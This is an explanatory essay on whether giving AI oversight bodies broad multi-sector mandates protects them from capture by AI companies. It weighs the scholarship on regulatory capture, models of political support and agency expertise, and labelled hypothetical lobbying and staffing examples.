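# Whether broad mandates protect AI oversight bodies from industry capture

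## What regulatory capture is and what makes a mandate broad

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shifts the rules that govern it, or the way officials apply them, towards its own interests and away from the public's. Scholars have written about it since the 1950s, focusing mostly on American regulators of railways, airlines, broadcasting, banking and oil. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject. A government can oversee AI by setting up a specialised agency, which regulates one industry or technology, or by giving the work to regulators whose remit covers many industries. People disagree about which kind of regulator would be easier for AI companies to capture, partly because they use the words "capture" and "broad" loosely.

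### When an agency counts as captured

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture strictly. Under their definition, an industry has captured regulation when, through its own deliberate action, it repeatedly turns a statute or an agency's enforcement of it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own, so one bad decision does not qualify.

Capture in this sense comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains more than it loses. The test is the effect on the public, whatever the regulator's motives, so an agency that acted only to please industry would still count as weakly captured if its rules did more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture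 is fairly common, which usually makes repair more sensible than abolition. They wrote against an older view, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit.

When Stigler wrote about capture, he had in mind rules that shut out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report that most of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried about rules that would be too weak or never be adopted, while only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition.

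According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone who claims that an agency has been captured must do three things. First, they must state what the public interest was, specifically enough that someone else could prove the statement wrong. Second, they must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

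By this standard, a decision that pleases industry does not prove capture on its own. Nearly every regulation makes somebody richer, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out. A rule may help firms by accident, as a by-product of serving the public, or because the firms had the better argument. Carpenter and Moss give the example of the American standard for cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had complied with it, they stopped asking for changes, and one economist concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but inertia, public support for the rule or the difficulty of changing any American regulation would also have led them to stop asking. Evidence of motive is hardly better. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it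 would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it contains only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter.

An obvious objection to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is that almost no case meets it. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss name only one case that comes close, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which American airlines could fly where. Even there, they find capture hard to prove. Bagley (2010), in *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, attributes the difficulty to having to establish whether the agency would have done its job more zealously without industry pressure. Usually nobody can tell, so an accusation of capture is as hard to refute as it is to prove.

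Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, proposes a less strict test. Most protective statutes tell an agency to protect people as far as is reasonable, while the regulated firms nearly always want less protection than that. If an agency keeps adopting the policies those firms favour, Shapiro would presume capture unless the agency can show that it did the best it could under its mandate. This test works well for flagging possible capture but is not enough to establish it, because it would also catch agencies that faithfully carry out an industry-friendly statute or the wishes of an elected government. The stricter test is therefore safer for comparing broad and narrow regulators, although it classes many famous cases as only "probable" or "partial" capture.

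Writing on AI often uses an even looser standard for capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and governments repeating industry's arguments. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their count is best read as a record of attempts and opportunities. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many disliked how much influence the industry already had.

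### How industry gains influence

The most familiar channel is money and political pressure. Bagley uses an example from air pollution to explain why firms have an advantage over the public. The owner of a coal-fired power plant has a lot to lose from a new rule and few fellow owners to organise, whereas a citizen who would like slightly cleaner air has little reason to campaign for it. Early theorists described an "iron triangle" in which firms supported members of a congressional subcommittee, who then pressured the agency. Firms can also pressure the agency directly with lawsuits or threats of political backlash, and an agency short of staff and allies will find either hard to withstand. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

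Industry can also gain influence through information, which is less visible. A regulator needs facts that only the firms have, and the firms choose what to hand over. Information capture is the influence an industry gains because the regulator depends on it for facts and analysis, or is overwhelmed by the material it sends. Shapiro stresses that this can happen to officials who sincerely want to protect the public. Researchers can look for it in the written comments that US agencies must invite before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 such comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. AI firms therefore do not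 appear to overwhelm regulators through public comments alone. The study did not cover private meetings or the information that companies withhold.

Regulators can also be captured through a shared outlook with industry, which the legal scholar James Kwak named "cultural capture". In Wallach's summary, regulators drift towards the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they meet face to face. This can happen without anyone offering them anything, and they may never notice it. In seven of the 17 interviews on AI, interviewees raised status in particular, saying that officials defer to technical expertise and that some like to be seen near famous technology executives. Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate this one. Carpenter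 and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty. They would count a shared outlook as capture only if firms had deliberately cultivated it for private gain and the public had lost by it.

The last main channel is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, or those firms' advisers. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, one who came from the industry may bring its assumptions, and a former official who now lobbies knows whom to contact. Wei and colleagues describe the case of Cédric O, a former French secretary of state who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have spared the company some requirements. This movement is hard to prevent in a young field. One of their interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few experts without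 ties to the industry.

### Capture and political control

An agency may be lenient toward an industry because elected officials or their staff directed it to be. This is political control, which differs from capture even when the results look the same. In the 1980s many observers thought that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put industry first. Bagley quotes two political scientists who found the agency "not so much captured by industry as donated to it" by President Reagan. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, gives another example. In 1981 Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel to the commission that enforces equal employment law. The commission's lawsuits fell almost at once, and they rose just as abruptly when he left. If industry had shaped the staff's outlook over years, that outlook would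 not have changed when one man left.

Capture is sometimes hard to distinguish from legitimate political direction, because an industry can get its way at an agency by helping to elect a president or by persuading one. The Carpenter and Moss test then depends on whether the industry's own efforts produced the president's instruction to the agency, or whether the president held those views anyway and voters had endorsed them. The answer affects the remedy, because more independence from politicians helps an agency whose political masters are controlled by an industry, but may leave another agency more exposed to influence from the firms it regulates. Carrigan and Poole report that scholars have argued both sides.

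### Two kinds of breadth

"Broad" causes as much confusion as "capture", because a mandate can be broad in two ways. A town's fire inspector visits bakeries, cinemas and garages, always to prevent fires. This mandate has sector breadth, meaning that it covers many industries. A harbour authority deals only with shipping, but its mandate has purpose breadth if it includes several goals, such as attracting ships to the port and stopping unsafe ones from sailing, which conflict. In the debate over who should oversee AI, a "broad mandate" ought to mean one with sector breadth.

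Real agencies show every combination of narrow and broad industry coverage with narrow and broad duties. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority has one industry and one job. The US Forest Service is broad in both respects, since it must protect wildlife and also provide for timber, grazing and mineral exploration on the same public land. Bagley distinguishes the two kinds of breadth and expects them to have opposite effects on capture. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil drilling until 2010, had to promote drilling, collect revenue from it and police its safety. An agency with conflicting duties has to put one of them first, and industry pressure can easily determine which. The EPA also has many duties, but they are mostly compatible, and it regulates so much of the economy that Bagley thinks it "exceedingly difficult for a single industry group to capture".

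Other writers do not separate the two kinds of breadth. Carrigan and Poole use "horizontal structure" for the whole range of an agency's assignments, and discuss the EPA's separate programmes for air, water and solid waste alongside the Forest Service's conflicting duties. Their main statistical evidence is that US regulators that also run non-regulatory programmes are, on average, worse at reaching their goals, and that employees of such agencies are less sure how their work relates to those goals. This finding is about breadth of purpose, and it concerns performance, which can be poor for reasons unrelated to capture. It is not evidence against a regulator that covers many industries, and Carrigan and Poole call the evidence on agencies that run several regulatory programmes relatively limited.

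An AI oversight body could easily end up with many purposes, whether or not it covers many sectors. Wei and colleagues collected 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, protecting privacy, innovation and competitiveness. A regulator that covers only AI might have to pursue most of them.

### Many uses, few developers

In most industries, you can roughly tell how many separate groups of firms a regulator will deal with from the number of sectors it covers, but this is not true of AI. One interviewee said AI is "coming for every sector and industry", and a body that oversaw all its uses would deal with hospitals, banks, schools and courts. But the leading models come from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Birhane and colleagues list ten firms under the name "Big AI". Four are better known for chips, devices,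 cloud computing or software. The other six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A regulator in Washington or London can therefore have authority over every use of AI and still deal with the same five or six developers of the leading models.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and finds all of them in AI: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources.

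The industries that use AI may still provide some counterweight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the economic interests of education, health care, finance, law, the media and other sectors, which gives each a reason to press a central AI regulator for something other than what developers want. Businesses that deploy AI can also conflict with those that build it. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to free the makers of general-purpose models from legal requirements and leave those requirements with deployers, who are unlikely to welcome that. But a hospital that objects to a developer's lobbying cannot tell the regulator how the developer trained its model. Sector breadth might therefore offset political pressure on an AI regulator but do little to reduce its need for developers' information.

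It is an open question whether a mandate covering many industries makes an AI oversight body harder for the AI industry to capture. Some argue that it does, because no single industry can easily dominate a regulator that deals with many. Others argue that breadth spreads expertise thin and leaves the regulator dependent on the firms it oversees. A third view is that breadth matters less than how the body is funded, what legal powers it has, and where its staff may work before and after their time there.

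## The argument that a broad mandate protects against capture

An agency that regulates one industry deals with the same firms year after year, and few outsiders have much reason to follow its decisions. Jonathan Macey, an American legal scholar, argued in 1992 that such an agency is easier to capture than one whose mandate covers several groups with different interests. His article, *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies*, set out what became the standard case for broad mandates.

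### Why industries get agencies of their own

Macey also argued that narrow agencies are often narrow by design. Legislators may limit an agency to a single industry because that industry wants them to. A law that favours an industry is worth little to it if a later government can get officials to apply the law differently. Having its own agency helps the industry prevent this, because its firms can keep influencing officials after the legislators who passed the law have left. Gersen's (2011) review of economic theories of bureaucracy, *Designing Agencies*, describes a similar motive behind other features of American agencies. For instance, legislators limit a president's power to dismiss agency heads partly to protect their own policies from whoever holds power next.

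The structure of the US Congress makes a narrow agency jurisdiction more valuable to an industry. Committees do most of the work on legislation and agency oversight, and members largely choose where they sit. *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation* (Weingast, 1981) reports that more than 80 per cent of new members got one of their first three choices out of 22 committees. Members tend to choose committees whose subjects matter to their districts. The result is the iron triangle of early capture theory, in which each industry has far more influence in its own area than over Congress as a whole. An agency that covers many industries should fit less neatly within one committee's jurisdiction.

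If Macey is right about legislators' motives, narrow agencies would look more captured than broad ones even if breadth made no difference, because legislators had created them for industries they already meant to favour. Merging such an agency into a larger one might then change little.

However, industries do not always want a new agency of their own. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, recounts the fight over who should protect American consumers of financial products after the 2008 crisis. Consumer groups wanted a separate agency. Financial firms wanted to leave the job with the existing bank regulators, which had largely neglected it. Since those regulators also covered only finance, the episode does not test whether covering more sectors protects against capture. It does suggest that firms care less about having a specialised regulator than about keeping one that already suits them.

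### Client politics and the economy-wide agencies

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "client politics" for government programmes that give most of their benefits to one fairly small interest while a large number of people bear the costs (*Bureaucracy*, 1989, quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2010). For example, a regulator that keeps air fares high benefits a few airlines at the expense of millions of passengers.

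Most health and safety regulation has a different pattern of winners and losers. Cleaner air benefits nearly everyone, but identifiable firms pay for it. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics" because passing such a law usually takes a determined politician or campaigner. Workplace safety sets employers against trade unions, which he called "interest-group politics" because both sides are organised. In both cases, the agency lacks a single grateful client.

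Many of these laws also applied across the economy. Bagley lists the Clean Water Act, the Occupational Safety and Health Act and the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and notes that after Congress passed them, it became much harder to argue that industry acquired regulation for its own benefit. In the closing chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter say that single-industry regulators have since become far less common.

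Wilson's account gives only limited support to broad mandates, because it depends on who bears a policy's costs and who benefits, and these can be the same whether an agency's mandate is broad or narrow. He put the car safety laws of the 1960s in the same category as clean air laws, although they applied to only one industry. His scheme is also better at explaining how an agency starts than what happens to it later. Firms that bear the costs of a safety law have a strong reason to keep trying to weaken it long after the campaigner who got it passed has moved on.

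Barkow is also cautious, saying only that a broad jurisdiction "may" help an agency resist any one interest group, and citing Macey. Like Bagley, she warns against giving an agency conflicting duties. She also considers sharing a job among several agencies. An industry would then have to influence all of them, but the agencies might fight over territory, or each might leave enforcement to the others. She spends most of the article recommending other safeguards, such as independent funding. Her article is about agencies that must protect the public from well-organised firms, where the pressure is one-sided. She says that other designs may be needed where powerful groups oppose each other, which is the situation where the strongest reason to expect protection from breadth applies.

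### How breadth could reduce an industry's influence

The economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 model of regulation shows how one group can check another. In the model, a regulator sets the price that an industry may charge and wants as much political support as possible. A higher price wins support from the industry, by raising its profits, and loses support from buyers. The regulator raises the price until the two effects balance:

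s × π′(p) = b

Here π′(p) is the extra profit the industry makes when the price p rises by a dollar, s is the support the regulator gains for each dollar of profit, and b is the support it loses from buyers for each dollar added to the price. At the price the industry would choose, profit is at its peak and π′(p) is zero, so the regulator can please buyers with a small cut that costs the industry almost nothing. It therefore sets a lower price. Weingast explains that the industry still does better than its customers because it is easier to organise.

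Suppose the regulator also oversees an industry that buys from the first industry, as aluminium smelters buy electricity. The smelters are few and well organised, and a price rise hurts them badly. If the regulator values their support, b rises and the regulated price falls. But this works only when industries are on opposite sides of the same decision. Ten industries that all wanted fewer safety inspections would push a common regulator the same way.

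The smelters could lobby an agency that regulated only electricity. Bringing them under the same agency helps only if it makes officials more likely to listen to them, perhaps because the officials already know their business or because the smelters' allies in Congress sit on the committee that oversees the agency. Weingast also considered the model better suited to single-industry agencies than to those that regulate across industries, where unions, consumer groups and environmentalists have influence as well.

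A broad mandate may also weaken each industry's motive to seek influence. An industry keeps the whole gain from a weaker rule that applies only to itself, but a weaker rule for everybody also benefits industries that didn't pay for the lobbying, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Appointments may work in a similar way. Weingast quotes the economist Roger Noll as observing that presidents rarely appoint commissioners whom the regulated industry opposes, since the industry watches these appointments closely and the public hardly notices them. An industry that accounted for a tenth of an agency's work would have less reason to watch and a weaker claim to a veto. But business has organisations that exist to solve the problem of sharing lobbying costs. Barkow recounts that the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from many industries, campaigned against the proposed consumer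 finance agency in 2009.

Another reason to expect less capture is that a broad agency can outlive any one of its industries. If an agency regulates only one industry and that industry shrinks, the agency's budget and its officials' jobs are at risk, so officials have a reason to avoid rules that would put firms out of business. The industry may also be the agency's main ally when Congress sets budgets. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Weingast cites, advised agencies that wanted money to "serve your clientele" and "expand your clientele". This argument assumes that officials care a good deal about the size of their agency, and Gersen reports that the evidence is mixed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, insisted in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007 that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many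 years that it could regulate tobacco.

Breadth might also make cultural capture less likely. Macey later wrote, in a passage Barkow quotes, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had too many members who "identified with the market participants they were ostensibly regulating". Staff at an agency that covers many industries can instead identify with a function, such as preventing accidents or detecting fraud, and apply the same skills across industries.

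An agency's internal arrangements can cancel this benefit. Carrigan and Poole conclude that the professional backgrounds of staff, and even the distance between their offices, can reinforce or reverse the effects of an agency's formal structure. A regulator with one office for banks and another for hospitals, each staffed by people from the industry it oversees, may behave like two narrow regulators.

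### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows when a broad mandate dilutes an industry's influence and when it does not. An industry would gain $1 billion if its regulator, which oversees no other industry, chose a lenient rule instead of a strict one. A $50 million campaign of lobbying and lawsuits would raise the chance of the lenient rule by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth $200 million on average (20 per cent of $1 billion), so the industry pays for it.

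Ten such industries, each with $1 billion at stake, could instead share one agency. If a rule becomes harder to influence in proportion to the number of industries it covers, because more officials, politicians and journalists take an interest in it, then the value of the same campaign depends on how the agency makes decisions.

| Arrangement | Change in the chance of a lenient rule | Value to an industry that spends $50 million |
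|---|---|---|
| The industry has its own agency | 20 points | $200 million |
| Common agency, one rule for all ten industries | 2 points | $20 million |
| Common agency, one rule, an opposing industry also spends $50 million | None | Nothing, beyond offsetting the other side |
| Common agency, a separate rule for each industry | 20 points | $200 million |

When one rule binds all ten industries, an industry that paid for the whole campaign would spend $50 million to gain $20 million. If the ten split the cost, each would pay $5 million and come out $15 million ahead. But an industry that paid nothing while the other nine paid $5 million each would come out $18 million ahead, because their $45 million would still raise the chance of leniency by 1.8 points. Each industry therefore has a reason not to pay, and the campaign may never happen. A trade association that could make all ten pay would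 remove this protection.

Conflicting interests among industries protect an oversight body more reliably, because this protection does not depend on industries failing to cooperate. If some industries would lose as much from leniency as others would gain, equally strong lobbying by the two sides cancels out, and officials hear the case against each side from people who know the subject.

A broad mandate gives no protection when the agency decides industry by industry. If it writes a separate rule for each of the ten industries, or grants exemptions to one industry at a time, each decision matters to only one industry. That industry's $50 million again buys 20 points, and the other nine have no reason to object. All ten could end up capturing the agency, each in its own area.

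The result also depends on a common rule being harder to move. If $50 million still bought 20 points, any one industry would be willing to pay for the whole campaign, and the other nine would benefit for free. Unequal stakes can also undo the dilution. If one of the ten industries has $10 billion at stake in the common rule, a change of 2 points is worth $200 million to it. That is as much as the campaign was worth to the industry with its own agency, so it will pay for the campaign alone.

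### Would the firms that use AI oppose those that build it?

Frontier developers are in much the same position as the industry with $10 billion at stake. Rules on general-purpose models affect their whole business, whereas a bank or a hospital uses AI as one tool among many. Sharing a broad regulator with other industries would therefore do little to discourage developers from lobbying. Protection would have to come from those other industries opposing them.

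Banks and hospitals would probably object if developers tried to leave them liable when an AI system unlawfully rejected loan applicants or missed a tumour. They would also benefit from a rule requiring developers to disclose test results and known faults, because they have to satisfy their own regulators. On these questions, a common AI regulator would hear from organised interests on both sides, like the electricity regulator that also oversees smelters.

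On other questions, users would have reason to side with developers. A rule that made models more expensive, delayed their release or restricted their uses would hurt both groups. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around one company's model might defend that company against a regulator that wanted to withdraw the model.

Rules aimed at the gravest risks, such as requirements to protect models from theft or to test before release whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, would apply almost entirely to frontier developers. Most banks and hospitals would have little reason to take part in making them. For these rules, a regulator with authority over every use of AI would in practice be regulating one industry, and its broad mandate would not protect it from capture.

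Industries that use AI might also seek exemptions from the regulator's remit. Banks and hospitals already have regulators they know, and financial firms fought to keep theirs when Congress was designing the consumer finance agency. If legislators exempted one such industry after another, the AI regulator would oversee only developers and would in practice become a specialised agency.

### What the argument predicts

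If the argument is right, a broad agency should defer to any one industry less often than a narrow agency with the same purpose, powers and funding. The difference should be largest for rules on which industries disagree, smaller for rules that bind them all alike, and absent from decisions about a single industry. An agency that takes on more industries should defer less to the first one, unless the new industries want the same things. Researchers can check these predictions by studying agencies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which began with railways, and the Federal Trade Commission, which covers much of the economy.

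The Consumer Product Safety Commission looks like a counterexample. When Congress created it in 1972, its broad remit covered about 10,000 products and more than a million producers and sellers. Barkow uses it to show how an agency that is independent on paper can be captured. The commission issued one safety standard in its first five years, for swimming pool slides, and only seven in its first ten. The law required it to invite outsiders to draft standards, but only industry groups could afford to draft them.

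The commission's record fits the argument better than it first appears to. The commission had a broad remit, but it set standards one product at a time, and a standard for pool slides matters to few firms besides those that make them. The invented example predicts no dilution in such cases.

The commission's budget also fell by 60 per cent after inflation between 1975 and 1990, and its staff by 41 per cent. Those cuts could explain its poor record even if industry had not captured it. But Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, points out that industry pressure on Congress may be why an agency lacks money or legal powers.

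The best test of the argument would be a broad agency with one clear purpose, adequate money and strong legal powers. If it repeatedly weakened common rules to suit one industry, over the objections of others, a broad mandate would have failed to prevent capture under the conditions that favour it most. It would also count against the argument if an agency stayed just as lenient towards its original industry after taking on others with opposing interests. Defenders can explain some failures by pointing out that the agency decided industry by industry. But regulators make many of their decisions, including licences, exemptions and enforcement cases, about one firm or one industry at a time, so the more often defenders rely on this explanation, the less protection they can claim for a broad mandate.

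## The argument that a broad mandate costs expertise and deepens dependence on industry

An official can reject a company's request on technical grounds only if someone at the agency understands the technology. Otherwise the official has to take the company's word, however many other industries the agency oversees. The case for specialised agencies starts from this need for expertise. A regulator with one subject can hire people who know it, give them similar problems year after year, and build up its own tests and data, so it can check what firms tell it. If the same budget had to cover ten subjects, the regulator would have fewer people on each and would rely more on firms for information. In a highly technical field, that dependence could easily outweigh any protection that breadth gives against political pressure.

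### How information becomes influence

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how an industry can gain control of a rule by supplying too much information. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how much anyone may send. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs, so lawyers have to choose their best points. A company commenting on a rule doesn't have to choose, and the agency has to read whatever it sends, a problem Wagner calls "filter failure".

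A well-funded firm can send letters and technical reports, ask for meetings, comment on the draft, petition the agency to reconsider the final rule, and threaten to sue. Each new technical issue makes the process more expensive for everyone else to follow. Groups that represent the public also find it harder to show donors what is at stake as the argument becomes more technical, so some drop out, occasionally halfway through. The agency then loses the people who would have shown which of the industry's claims were weak or irrelevant, and its staff are left with only the industry's evidence and legal threats. They may still reject many of the industry's points, but the rule is likely to shift on some of them. Wagner writes that when time is short, staff may even be relieved to let industry write the rule, because that is the quickest way to finish it.

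Wagner argues that this can happen even when the dominant firms are not trying to manipulate anyone, though Carpenter and Moss would not count such cases as capture.

Wagner's main examples are pollution and toxics rules at the EPA, the agency Bagley cites as broad and hard to capture. If Wagner is right, that breadth gives little protection when a rule is technical and only one industry can afford to keep arguing about it. But a specialised agency also has to read the comments on its rules, so breadth makes the problem worse only if it leaves fewer knowledgeable people to read them.

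A broad mandate could also help. One remedy Wagner proposes is to make powerful interests compete with each other, as industries with opposing interests might do under a common regulator.

### What commenters tell AI regulators

The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues, which found that businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters, partly tests Wagner's account for AI. The researchers searched the Federal Register, where US agencies announce proposed rules and requests for information, and kept only those of the 208 results that were closely about AI and had led to a government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates and the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources that each remaining comment cited.

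Businesses submitted the most comments, at 709. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

The lower figures for businesses are only weak evidence against information capture. Wagner worries about the volume of material, and adjusting for length removes much of that from the comparison. A company that filed 200 pages with few citations would have a low citation rate. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments, where a firm might put its technical reports. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government documents at 2.3 times, so firms may leave some of the citing to their associations. The researchers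 could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule.

The figures on self-citation bear more directly on expertise. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, but it shows why a regulator needs staff who can judge a technical paper for themselves.

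### A regulator that cannot learn on its own

The political scientist Nolan McCarty extended the idea of dependence with a formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm or industry. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The main result is that as policy becomes more complex, regulation moves closer to what the firm wants.

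A simplified calculation, which is not McCarty's own, shows why an agency in this position must either defer to the firm or regulate badly. Suppose the result of a policy depends on the policy itself and on a technical factor that only the firm can observe. The agency wants a result of 0, the firm wants a result of b, and the harm to the public is the square of the distance from 0. If the agency lets the firm choose, the harm is b². If the agency chooses without knowing the technical factor, it will be right on average but will miss by a typical amount σ, and the average harm is σ². The agency therefore does better to defer whenever

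b² < σ²

If b is 3 and σ is 5, deferring to the firm causes harm of 9 and acting alone causes average harm of 25, so even an agency that cares only about the public will defer. If the agency hires experts who reduce σ to 2, acting alone causes average harm of only 4, so it can overrule the firm.

Breadth matters in this calculation if it spreads experts so thinly that σ rises. But McCarty's model covers a single firm or industry and does not compare broad agencies with narrow ones. Taken literally, the model also undermines the case for specialisation, because the agency in it has no independent source of expertise. The case for a specialised AI agency holds only if AI is too complex for generalists to regulate well but not for specialists.

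McCarty also finds that when the agency and the firm want different things, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears the agency will use the results against it. For instance, a developer that invented a better test for dangerous capabilities might give its regulator grounds for stricter limits. A demanding agency could therefore have less information, unless it could order tests or run its own.

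McCarty (2013) recounts in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that after the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to restructure the financial industry, for example by breaking up large banks. Others preferred to keep its structure and strengthen the regulatory agencies, and Congress largely took that course. Weber (2012) warned in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture* that financial regulators who rely on industry for information risk a form of capture that comes from complexity. Most of these regulators already specialised in finance, so specialisation alone had not removed the danger.

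### How tasks compete inside an agency

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why giving people several tasks can lead them to neglect some. In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and earns a reward of r₁ or r₂ for each hour spent on them. Only total effort is tiring, so the employee's payoff is

r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

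where C is the cost of the effort. If r₁ is larger than r₂, moving an hour from the second task to the first always raises the payoff, and the employee drops the second task altogether. Managers can reward only what they can measure, so the neglected task tends to be the one whose results are hard to see. In practice, officials who care about the neglected work will still do some of it, but they will be doing it against their own interests.

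Carrigan and Poole describe this pattern at US agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has traditionally spent much more time on rules about accidents than on rules about long-term health risks, because accidents are easier to identify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on approving new medicines and paid less attention to those already on sale.

In neither example did the problem depend on how many industries the agency covered, and an AI regulator would face the same problem whether its mandate was broad or narrow. It could count the complaints it resolved, but not the disasters it prevented. A broad mandate would add more work with results that can be counted. Thousands of people might complain about software that rejected their job or loan applications, and each case would have a visible outcome. Studying whether a frontier model could hide its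 abilities from testers might take a year and produce nothing to report.

When an agency has several goals, its staff also have to work out which comes first, a problem researchers call "priority goal ambiguity". In the studies that Carrigan and Poole review, staff with many goals spend more time working out their priorities and tend to be less motivated. The former US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to remove illegal immigrants and help needed foreign farm workers enter the country, and the conflict between these goals lowered morale.

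An agency can reduce the ambiguity by putting one goal first. The legal scholar Eric Biber examined one such case, the US Forest Service, in a 2009 article on agencies with many goals. The Forest Service put timber production first and hired and trained rangers to share that priority. This kept decisions fairly consistent across scattered forests, but the agency's other goals suffered. The law partly compensates by requiring agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing anything that might harm an endangered species. Governments could similarly require regulators with broad mandates to consult a specialist body before approving a high-risk use of AI.

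Most of this research concerns breadth of purpose, so it supports giving an AI regulator one clear goal more strongly than it supports limiting the regulator to one industry.

Combining tasks also has benefits. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the Fed's bank supervision and its central banking work each helped with the other. A broad AI regulator might likewise notice that a fault reported by a hospital had also affected a bank using the same model. It could keep its staff focused by dividing them into separate offices, but Carrigan and Poole warn that doing so can lose the benefits of sharing information.

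### An invented staffing example

The harm from spreading experts thinly depends on how much of their work the different fields can share. Suppose a regulator employs 100 technical staff, frontier developers release 20 major models a year, and checking one model properly takes a team of ten people three months. Each team can then check four models a year.

| Arrangement | Staff testing frontier models | Models checked each year | Staff left for other work on frontier models |
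|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 work on frontier models | 50 | 20 of 20 | 50 |
| Ten fields, with 10 staff each | 10 | 4 of 20 | None |
| A common testing team of 30, plus 7 staff in each of ten fields | 30 | 12 of 20 | 7 |

The specialised regulator can check every model and still has 50 people to write rules, read companies' submissions and develop better tests. If the regulator instead divides its staff equally among ten fields, including frontier models, it has to accept the developers' own accounts of 16 models. It has nobody left to write the rules, so it may depend on developers for those too.

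Small groups also lose knowledge more easily. If each employee has a 1 in 5 chance of leaving in a given year, a regulator with five experts on biological weapons has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing all of them that year, compared with 1 in 5 for a regulator with only one.

The common testing team makes up for much of the lost expertise. Hospitals, banks and schools may all use the same few models, so one set of tests can serve every field. Shared tests work less well for questions specific to one field, such as whether an AI system reads scans accurately.

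In the example, both regulators also have the same total number of staff. A broad regulator with 1,000 technical staff could assign 100 to frontier models, as many as the specialised regulator has. The argument against breadth therefore depends on legislators giving an agency a broad mandate without a matching budget, as they did with the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

### Proposals for an AI agency and the comparison with the FDA

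Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed a specialist federal agency in his 2017 paper "An FDA for Algorithms". The agency could keep some algorithms off the market until it approved them. In 2022 Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create an expert commission for digital platforms. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable AI models. Altman's request is consistent both with the view that AI needs expert regulators and with Macey's view that industries like to have agencies of their own.

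The FDA appeals to supporters of a dedicated agency because drug companies cannot sell a new medicine without its approval. The companies must bring it evidence, and it can refuse approval if the evidence is poor. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, considers this control over market entry critical to the FDA's effectiveness. In terms of McCarty's model, this control gives the agency another way to learn, because a firm has to reveal what it knows to sell its product.

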